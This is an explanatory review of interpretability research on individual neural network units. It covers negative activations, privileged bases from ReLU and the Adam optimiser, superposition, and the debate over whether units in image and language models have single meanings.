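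They checked this impression with 48 people, using 15 directions from each of three layers. Each direction was the centre of a cluster of similar states. For each direction, participants saw six image crops with very high activations and had to choose the crops with the highest and lowest activations from nine new ones. Participants identified the highest well in all three layers, but they were significantly better at identifying the lowest in the first layer than in the middle and late ones.

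This counts against reading the minus sign as "opposite" in deeper layers, at least when people judge. The test did favour the positive side, because the centre of a cluster marks where states are common, and its reverse need not mean anything. But Hamblin and colleagues saw the same pattern in the example images for single units.

Hamblin and colleagues argue that the size of a negative pre-activation doesn't affect the network's output, because ReLU sets all negative values to zero. On their account, negative weights matter when an image also contains something that excites the unit. A banana detector, for instance, might respond to a duck's bill unless other features of the duck brought the sum back down to zero. For one unit, the picture with the lowest activation suggested that smooth, blurry patterns inhibit it. They argue that the purpose of these weights is to keep the unit's response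 moderate when blur appears together with something exciting, rather than to produce a large negative response to blur.

They therefore recommend looking at *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. For a curve detector, some of these images contain one curve in the preferred orientation and another elsewhere in the opposite orientation. What excites this unit and what inhibits it are recognisable opposites, even though the unit is not in the first layer.

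Superposition complicates this method in deeper layers. When features share units, some of the inhibition only cancels accidental excitation from unrelated features. Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks with too few hidden units and found strong excitation and inhibition from inputs unrelated to the output. In InceptionV1, the same images tended to be tense for many units in deep layers, as expected if interference were the cause. An image of a dog's face might then appear on the list for a unit that has nothing to do with dogs.

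### Do language models use their negative values?

Smooth activation functions let some negative values through, but researchers often treated those values as inactive, as if the units were still ReLUs. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested this assumption by setting only the negative pre-activations of selected units to zero. They chose about 1% of the units in each layer, those whose pre-activations on real text departed furthest from a bell curve.

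In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, this small change made the models much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. When Kong and colleagues altered the most ordinary units instead, they had to change about 20% to 50% of each layer, depending on the model, to do the same damage to general text prediction. That larger change left grammar mostly intact but did more harm to other abilities. In Llama, it raised the error on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning by an average of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for altering the 1% of unusual units.

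The negative values clearly matter, but none of the simple readings fits them well. These units gave quite different negative values to similar inputs, especially function words such as determiners and prepositions. Two negative numbers of different sizes can stand for different things, so a single label for the negative side would miss the distinction. The experiment doesn't show whether the positive side of the same units has a related function, because Kong and colleagues did not alter it.

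Gerstner and Schütze examined six gated units in the last layers of another model, OLMo-7B. One of them promotes the word "when" with its *negative* activations, which occur when the model's state points to other time-related words but not to "when". Its positive activations suppress "when" further. Someone who looked only at the positive activations would miss the unit's most useful output.

Another unit concerns the word "again". Its strong negative activations occur in text with no obvious connection to the word. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the state sometimes points away from "again" by accident, because the model has more concepts than dimensions, and that the unit corrects this. Its weaker negative activations occur where "again" would be a plausible next word, and they make the model more likely to predict it. If this is right, the unit's negative activations do different things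 at different strengths, and a collection of the most extreme examples would show only the correction. The six units were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, so they show what units can do but not how units typically behave.

### Why auditors examine the poles separately

A list of only a gated unit's highest activations leaves out half of what the unit can do, and the choice of half is arbitrary. A list that mixes the highest and lowest activations can make the unit look muddled even when each end is clear, for example when one end responds to legal terms and the other to cooking.

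Nick Cammarata of Goodfire therefore counted poles instead of units in an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, according to extracts from the October 2026 essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. This standard is more lenient than requiring a whole unit to have one meaning. If the two poles of a unit were independent in this respect, both would have one main job in about 81% of units, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

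Cammarata's best-known example, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, does have related poles. Cammarata argues that it detects V-shaped contours, and according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, rounded shapes push it in the other direction. That fits the "opposite" reading, although Hamblin and colleagues' participants struggled to find opposites in the same network. Both findings could be right, because someone who thinks of the unit as a detector of cats and cars has no reason to choose a round object as its opposite unless they notice the V shape.

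One example can't show how common such pairs are, and the 90% figure would be the same whether the poles of each unit were opposites or unrelated. A version of Hamblin and colleagues' test could measure this in language models. Judges would read a description of one pole and try to pick its partner from among the poles of other units. If the poles were unrelated, the judges would do no better than chance.

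## Are a network's own units better axes than any other directions?

Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job would be less remarkable if 90% of random mixtures of units did too. To find out whether units are special, we have to run the same test on random directions. The two best-known comparisons in image networks seemed to contradict each other.

### Random directions can look as coherent as units

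Szegedy and colleagues started from the usual way of studying unit *i*, which is to find the image that activates it most:

x′ = argmax_{x ∈ I} ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

Here *I* is a set of held-out images, meaning images that played no part in training, and φ(x) is the layer's state for image *x*. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, and e_i is the direction of unit *i*. They also collected the images that came close to the maximum. Then they replaced the unit with a random direction *v*:

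x′ = argmax_{x ∈ I} ⟨φ(x), v⟩

They did this with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and with AlexNet, an early photo classifier. The held-out images were the MNIST test set and AlexNet's validation set. For the digits, they printed a row of about ten images for each unit or direction and described what the images had in common. One unit's row consisted of 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. One random direction's row was all 2s with a loop at the lower left. The photos for AlexNet's random directions also seemed to belong together, so they concluded that the unit basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

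The comparison was by eye, with no score, and people can usually find something that ten digits have in common. Some descriptions were loose for both units and random directions. One unit, for example, was described as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke".

### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgement with a measurement. They assembled a set of images called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts. The concepts are colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. *Network Dissection* treats each channel of a convolutional layer as one unit and scores it in four steps:

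1. Record the channel's activation at every position of every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, and highlight the pixels above the threshold.
3. Compare the highlighted pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept.
4. Give the unit the label of the concept that matches best.

The measure of a match is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

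IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

*M* is the set of pixels that the unit highlights in an image, *L* is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the dataset. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels in total, the concept covers 2,000, and 300 pixels are in both sets, the union has 2,700 pixels and the IoU is about 0.11. The score falls both when a unit responds to other things and when it misses examples of the concept.

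A unit counts as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit highlights as many pixels as the concept covers, only about 8% of them need to fall on the concept. Changing the threshold changes the number of detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that it doesn't change how networks rank against each other. The method can't recognise a concept that Broden lacks. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the distinct concepts for which it has a detector.

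### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues applied this score to conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify places, which has 256 channels. They drew a random rotation *Q* of the 256-dimensional activation space and scored the new axes as if they were units. Each new axis mixes all 256 channels, with weights typically around 1/16 in size.

The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts, and with partial rotations the number fell gradually as the angle grew. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts the axes matched, but not how many.

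The rotation loses no information, because the layers above can undo it, just as adjusting the decoder undid the change of axes in the four-pixel example.

A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated features. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the upper layers from random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with rotated ones. We therefore can't tell from a classifier's accuracy whether its units are interpretable.

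They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two networks, each trained on a different dataset. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the network that started with more.

### How both findings can be true

The two tests use different amounts of evidence. A viewer who judges ten images sees only a direction's strongest responses. IoU is calculated from all of the top 0.5% of activations, which would be about 42,000 positions in 50,000 photographs with 13 by 13 positions each, and from every labelled example that the direction missed.

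Zhou and colleagues found that, for most concepts, the best single unit had a higher IoU than the best rotated axis and its top images looked more consistent. But the two kinds of evidence conflicted for one rotated axis that matched heads. Its top images looked highly consistent, even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best unit.

A random direction can also share its top images with a single unit. Suppose one unit responds very strongly to a few photographs of buses. Any direction that gives this unit a fairly large positive weight may rank those photographs first, and a viewer would see a row of buses. Further down the ranking, other units would matter more and the images would have less in common.

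About a fifth of the distinct concepts still had detectors after the rotation. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units, and describes this as broadly consistent with both studies. The random directions it displays are not a fair sample, because the researchers picked them by hand for being interpretable.

### Removing a unit or a random direction

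Both tests so far rely on people to judge images or label the concepts in them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, instead removed units and measured how much accuracy fell on each class. In an AlexNet trained on places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

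To remove a random direction, they rotated the state, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated it back. In both AlexNet and the newer ResNet18, removing a unit concentrated the damage on particular classes more than removing a random direction did. The two kinds of removal had very similar effects on overall accuracy, so anyone who measured only that could easily have missed that units were special.

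Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from VGG-16. When they removed the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that a few units can carry most of what the network uses to recognise a class. It is weaker evidence that units are better than other axes, because removing 20 well-chosen directions that mix units might lower accuracy as much.

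### Why ReLU singles out the unit axes

A *privileged basis* is one that the network's design or training singles out, making its axes more likely to be meaningful. The four-pixel network is linear, so its design doesn't single out a basis. ReLU singles out the unit axes because it acts on each unit separately.

Take a layer of two units with the pre-activations (1, −1), and rotate by 45 degrees anticlockwise, which turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The order of the two operations matters:

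| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then rotate | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Rotate, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

Rotating the second result back gives (1, −1), so the rotated network keeps the −1 that ReLU sets to zero in the original. The two networks compute different functions, and no rotation after the ReLU can correct the difference. The only changes of axes that can be undone after ReLU without altering the function are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers.

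ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training can favour features that line up with units. Suppose a network stores feature A along (0.71, 0.71) and feature B along (0.71, −0.71). An input with only B, at strength 1.41, has the pre-activations (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). An input with both A and B at strength 0.71 also gives (1, 0), so later layers can't distinguish the two inputs. If each feature had its own unit and only positive strengths, ReLU would leave both features intact.

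By this argument, the rotation in Network Dissection didn't reduce accuracy because it came after the ReLU in conv5, the step that sets the unit axes apart from other directions. The argument doesn't prove that each unit will have a single meaning. Many units respond to several things that look unrelated, which needs a separate explanation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that particular axes help a network do its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers, pushing some to match the axes of a reference network and others to avoid them. The matching networks classified images more accurately, whichever layer the researchers chose, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But the measure of alignment also depends on the overall arrangement of the states, so the networks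 that had to avoid the reference may have done worse because their arrangement was worse, not just their axes.

If training favours certain axes, those axes, unlike arbitrary ones, should also recur in separately trained networks. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that axes were consistent across image networks with different designs and training goals, and between networks and brains.

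### Batch normalisation and dropout

*Batch normalisation* is a common training technique that subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. When Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of interpretable units fell significantly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues later found that it also made individual units in all the convolutional layers matter less to particular classes.

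Bau and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, smoothing out differences in scale, and so lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. The result would resemble their random rotation. But full whitening also removes correlations between units, whereas batch normalisation rescales each unit separately. ReLU also still acts along the unit axes, so batch normalisation does not make a rotation any more harmless.

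Batch normalisation doesn't rule out interpretable units. In the longer study, ResNet-152, which uses batch normalisation throughout, had detectors for more distinct concepts than any other network, partly because its last convolutional layer is very wide. VGG had the most relative to its number of units.

*Dropout* is more direct evidence that treating the unit axes differently from other directions, as ReLU also does, can make units less meaningful. It switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied dropout to half the channels in conv5, it scattered information about each class across the units, and far fewer units were interpretable.

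### Axes that the optimiser singles out

The argument from ReLU doesn't apply to a language model's residual stream. Layers read from the stream and add to it through weight matrices, so we can cancel any rotation of the stream by changing those matrices, as in the four-pixel autoencoder. The stream's axes should therefore be arbitrary.

In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream aren't arbitrary axes. Tim Dettmers found that a few of them in large models hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) later reported the same effect in a model with 200 million weights, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would be spread over many coordinates.

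They measured this with *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by their variance squared. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few entries are extreme. A state with one entry of 10 and 99 zeros has a kurtosis of about 98. If each feature had a random direction, the entries of a state would look like draws from a bell curve. The kurtosis of the model's states was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

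Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **Layer normalisation** depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the extreme values remained.
- **Rounding errors** might make it useful to keep large and small numbers in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model barely changed its predictions, and models trained with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers did just as well.
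- **The optimiser**, the procedure that updates the weights during training, was the main remaining suspect. They used one called Adam.

Simple gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its *gradient*, which measures how much that weight affects the error. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. For two weights with gradients of 3 and 1, gradient descent moves along (3, 1), but Adam's first step moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, calculate Adam's step there and turn it back, the step is along (1, 0). Gradient descent gives (3, 1) with either set of axes. Adam therefore depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights, much as ReLU depends on the unit axes.

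Elhage and colleagues did not conclusively attribute the privileged basis to the Adam optimizer, but later experiments strengthened the evidence that Adam causes it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme coordinates in a model with 12 million weights. The privileged basis disappeared when they trained the model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead.

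SGD differs from Adam in other ways, including speed, so a cleaner test is to keep Adam and change only its axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) does this with OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients before calculating their typical sizes. OrthoAdam almost eliminated the extreme values. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to compress, reviews these and similar results and concludes that the extreme values are mostly an unnecessary by-product of training.

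### Do the residual stream's axes mean anything?

An axis with extreme values is unusual, but it may not mean anything. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested meaning more directly in 12 language models. They compared each model's residual stream with a target, such as the units of another model or the activity of small brain regions in people reading the same sentences. For each target unit or brain region, they found the single axis that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation again on held-out sentences. They repeated this after random rotations.

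| Target | Correlation with the model's own axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain activity, first set of sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain activity, second set of sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. All 12 models did better with their own axes in both brain comparisons, as did all 12 pairs of models. The axes also matched linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is, better than random directions did, though not in every model. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because its huge activations inflated the results.

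They also searched for the rotation whose axes best matched each target, and these axes did much better than the model's own. Some gap is inevitable because they chose the rotation to maximise the match. But a single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks at once did about as well as separate ones, so the model's own axes are not the best available for these features.

In image networks, the units' own axes come much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same state for more purposes. However, image networks usually apply ReLU or a similar function to each unit, while the residual stream has no such function, so the kind of layer may explain more of the gap than language does.

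In the Pythia family of models, the advantage of the model's own axes was close to zero before training and grew to about 0.014, mostly late in training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead some coordinates of the stream to take most of their input from a few units inside the layers, where a nonlinear function does act on each unit separately. Those coordinates would then get their meaning from those units. They have not yet tested this explanation.

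## Why do some units respond to things that look unrelated?

ReLU encourages features to line up with units during training, but many units still respond to several things that people see as unrelated. Such units are called *polysemantic*. The best-known is unit 55 in mixed4e, a late layer of InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces, foxes and the fronts of cars. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* dates its discovery to 2017, and *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues, made it the standard example.

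A unit that responds to unrelated things is hard to visualise. Activation maximisation might produce an image of a cat, a car or a blend of the two, and a viewer could not tell from any of these what else the unit responds to.

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share units because there are fewer units than features. In October 2026 Cammarata proposed instead that cat faces and car fronts share a shape that researchers had overlooked.

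### Three features in two units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) is the standard account of superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why superposition is useful. If each of a network's 1,000 units stood for one concept, the network could represent at most 1,000 concepts. That is not many, because recognising dogs alone takes several concepts, such as a dog's face.

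A small example shows how features can share units. Suppose a layer of two units, which can hold negative values, has to store three features: cat, car and bird. The three directions are as far apart as possible when they are 120 degrees from each other:

cat = (0.87, 0.5)

car = (−0.87, 0.5)

bird = (0, −1)

A later layer can estimate how much of a feature is present by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each feature also affects the estimates of the other two. This is called *interference*. For cats, the result is

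estimate of cat = cat − 0.5 × car − 0.5 × bird

where the words on the right stand for the true strengths.

| Image contains | State | Cat estimate | Car estimate | Bird estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a car | (−0.87, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| a bird | (0, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| a cat and a car | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

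When only one feature is present, applying a ReLU to the estimates removes all the interference. When a cat and a car are both present, each is estimated at half its true value, and when all three features are present, they cancel out.

The second unit in this layer is polysemantic. Its activation is 0.5 for a cat and 0.5 for a car, so its top images would include both. The pairing is arbitrary. If we swapped the directions for car and bird, the network would make the same errors, but the second unit would respond to cats and birds.

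Superposition works better when the features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature appears independently in 1% of images, always at strength 1. The total squared error of the three estimates, after the ReLU, then averages about 0.00015. If the network instead gave cats and cars a unit each and always guessed the average for birds, the error would be about 0.0099, or 65 times larger. But if each feature appeared in half of all images, the error would be 0.56 with superposition and only 0.25 with separate units for cats and cars.

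Adding more features to the same two units makes the errors worse. Five features fit if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Astral Codex Ten warns that a network of this kind might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". If the apple direction lies between the other two, their sum points in the apple direction. The estimate is then 0.62 for apple, which is absent, and only 0.19 each for dog and heart.

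Interference is much weaker in wide layers. With 1,000 units, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 0.03 in size, so a layer can store far more than 1,000 features if few of them are active at once. In ReLU layers such as InceptionV1's, activations can't be negative, so no two states can be more than 90 degrees apart. Any interference between features stored as such states is positive, and the next layer has to remove it with negative weights or a bias.

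### Several meanings without superposition

Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. The features may be perpendicular to each other but not lined up with the units. The network may represent features nonlinearly. Or it may build its representations without separate features.

A unit can respond to two unrelated features even when their directions are perpendicular. If cats have the direction (0.71, 0.71) and cars have (0.71, −0.71), unit 1 responds to both, even though there are as many units as features and the features don't interfere. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for the three features above, because there are only two axes. A unit might also represent features nonlinearly, for example by outputting about 1 for cats and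 about 2 for cars, so that later layers could tell them apart by the size of the activation.

A unit may also respond to a property that the viewer hasn't thought of. In the eight-unit code for coloured shapes, the unit for green responds to green squares and green circles. A colour-blind viewer might see only a mixture of shapes and call the unit polysemantic.

### The V shape

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the cat and car unit is one such case. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes looking again at a familiar grid of the unit's top images, asking for the first time what single thing it might detect, and seeing within seconds that it was a V shape.

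Other images fit the V-shape explanation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train. It also says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This claim is narrower than saying the unit detects any V, because a pure V detector should respond just as strongly to a letter V on a sign.

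Cammarata's more general idea is *recursive generalisation*, in which a unit starts by responding to one idea and branches into related ones during training. One language-model unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the unit only after training might think it responded to both the letters and the phrase by accident.

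Inputs that look unrelated can share something that shows only once some of them are decoded. In a passage thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a unit in a leading language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and to some Bengali text. The decoded web addresses contained "pr" words.

The essay also rejects the original evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog units in a later layer. The team concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later units to recover. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. If nothing recovers the car feature from those units, they aren't storing it in the way the three-feature example requires.

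The strongest evidence that a shortage of units can't fully explain why some respond to unrelated things comes from retraining InceptionV1. When the team first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but added newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In this version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret, even though the number of units hadn't changed. Better tools for studying units can't fully explain the difference either, because the deep layers were still hard to interpret when Cammarata retrained the original design.

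Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found them broadly legible at every size. Small networks had one unit for cars in general, whereas large ones had units for particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that a network short of units starts combining unrelated things. However, the calculation above shows that networks should sometimes drop features instead of combining them, especially common features. An image classifier with a limited set of labels may have few features rare enough to be worth superposing, whereas a language model has to handle a huge number of rare names and facts.

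### How many units have one meaning?

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is the preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In a smaller sample limited to strong activations, about 97% of what Cammarata examined was not an arbitrary mixture.

These figures are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023 Anthropic concluded that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata notes that the median unit in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer AI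 tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning.

| Share | Model | What was counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 units | An automatic description predicts the activations well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 random units | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job |

The sample of 500 random units is large enough, since the sampling error on 70% is only about 4 percentage points either way. The main difference is the standard. The 2023 project had one language model write a description of each unit, then tested how well a model could predict the unit's activations from that description. A unit with one clear main function might fail this test because the description was poor or because its weaker activations didn't fit the description. thezvi also cautions that the two figures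 in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable.

Weak activations affect the newer figures too. Cammarata describes a unit that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how many of the weaker responses one counts and how broadly one defines a job. An automated tool also assigned this unit some "unrelated jobs" that it didn't have. Often the unit was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says the overall percentage should not be taken as precise, and included it partly because early readers wanted a rough number.

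### Descriptions that predict activations

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used stricter tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its units for each piece of text. It first tested how much weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these units to zero on each pass through the model. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. Most of a unit's influence came from activations in the top 3% or, on the negative side, the bottom 3%.

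This makes it more reasonable to judge units by their strong activations, as Cammarata does. Weak activations may still matter, because a small rise in the average error could hide a large rise on unusual text.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each unit's strong activations by what they do in the network, not by whether the texts look similar. They traced which earlier units caused each activation and which later units used it. They call each group of similar traces a *mode*. Most units had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the unit's effect.

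They also had AI agents write a description of each unit and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When they replaced a unit's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, the model recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore after the unit's removal.
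- The agents could write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The 95% is less impressive than the other two results, because random text is an easy comparison. A description that mentioned only ships would pick out most passages about the Titanic, even if the unit ignored every other ship. Writing new text that activates the unit is harder, since a description that only listed past examples would give little guidance. But a polysemantic unit could pass this test too, if the agent wrote about only one of its meanings. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units really are polysemantic.

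### What a unit adds to the output

A unit that responds to many things may still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what units in language models contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A unit's contribution to the output is close to what Lehky and Sejnowski called its projective field. Shone and Dunlap interpreted each unit's output weights with a tool called the J-lens, then tested their interpretations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers.

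One unit in Llama 3.1 8B is active in questions about a password-cracking program and about the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and John wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the unit doesn't mention the name. The unit's negative activations make "John" more likely, much as those of the unit in OLMo-7B do for "when".

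Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases rather than units, it doesn't mean that 99% of units have one meaning.

In the three-feature example, an image of a cat makes unit 2 add 0.25 to both the cat and car estimates, while unit 1 adds 0.75 to the cat estimate and subtracts 0.75 from the car estimate. Unit 2 therefore adds to an unrelated concept whenever a cat appears, and unit 1 cancels that addition. If language models worked like this, Shone and Dunlap should have found many more cases. In a wide layer, however, a unit's unwanted contributions could be spread so thinly over hundreds of features that none would register as a second concept.

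Another experiment tested how units store facts. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, but those units generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This fits a distributed code whose parts each have a meaning, like the eight-unit code for coloured shapes.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether units are useful in practice. The units they chose for detecting harmful text generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a unit's output weights worked about as well as trained methods. Because the researchers chose the units for each task, these results show that some units are useful, but not that most are.

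Arora and colleagues found that *circuits*, the sets of components that together carry out a task, are as sparse when made of units as when made of the features of sparse autoencoders. They used this finding to build a method for tracing circuits directly through the units. If language models spread each feature over many units, circuits made of units should be much larger than circuits made of dictionary features, just as "cat" in the three-feature example takes two units but would need only one entry in a perfect dictionary. Equal sparsity therefore counts against heavy spreading, unless the autoencoders failed to find the right features. It doesn't show that each unit in a circuit has one meaning, because a circuit of a few polysemantic units would be just as sparse.

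Even if every unit represented only one concept, there could still be superposition in the residual stream between layers. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 units, and they all write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. If even a tenth of those units represented different concepts, the stream would have about 19 concepts for every number, and their directions would have to overlap.

### Objections to the essay

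Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda finds the work interesting but says it does not significantly change the overall picture, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

People can easily find something in common between almost any set of things. To illustrate Cammarata's idea, Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary unit that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and explains that Italy produces all of them. A determined observer could probably have found a link between five random products too. Recursive generalisation makes this problem worse, because a long enough chain of related ideas can connect almost anything. Tigges and colleagues list a unit for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Colorado has tornadoes,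 so someone could count the two as related, but they could have done the same if the rare mode had been for skiing.

Counting meanings is only part of Cammarata's case. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, Cammarata calls the question of single meanings "almost the wrong question" and suggests asking what a unit lets through and what it keeps out. This avoids the argument over what counts as one thing, but makes the 90% figure less important.

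Nanda also objects that understanding individual units does not fully explain the network. Hindustan Times paraphrases Nanda's example, in which a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active with a unit for socks. Labelling each unit would not reveal this, because the meaning would belong to the combination.

The number of active units makes the problem harder. In an experiment on a much newer model, Tigges and colleagues ignored the weakest 92.2% of activations. If the same could be done in GPT-2 XL, about 24,000 activations would remain for every token. Someone with an accurate label for each would still have to work out what they meant together. This objection applies to pictures of units as well as descriptions, and it would hold even if Cammarata were right about every unit.

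### How to tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that units will respond to things that look unrelated at first. They differ on why those things share a unit, so a good test has to measure whether the grouping is arbitrary.

One way to test whether the things a unit responds to are related is to use judges who don't know which groupings are real. Suppose a unit responds to two clusters of images. Researchers could show the judges one cluster and ask whether it belongs with the unit's other cluster or with one that activates a different unit about as often. If superposition had paired the clusters arbitrarily, the judges would be right about half the time. With 200 units, a score above about 57% would be hard to attribute to luck. The comparison allows for people's ability to find a link between almost any two things, because they could also find one with the cluster from the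 different unit.

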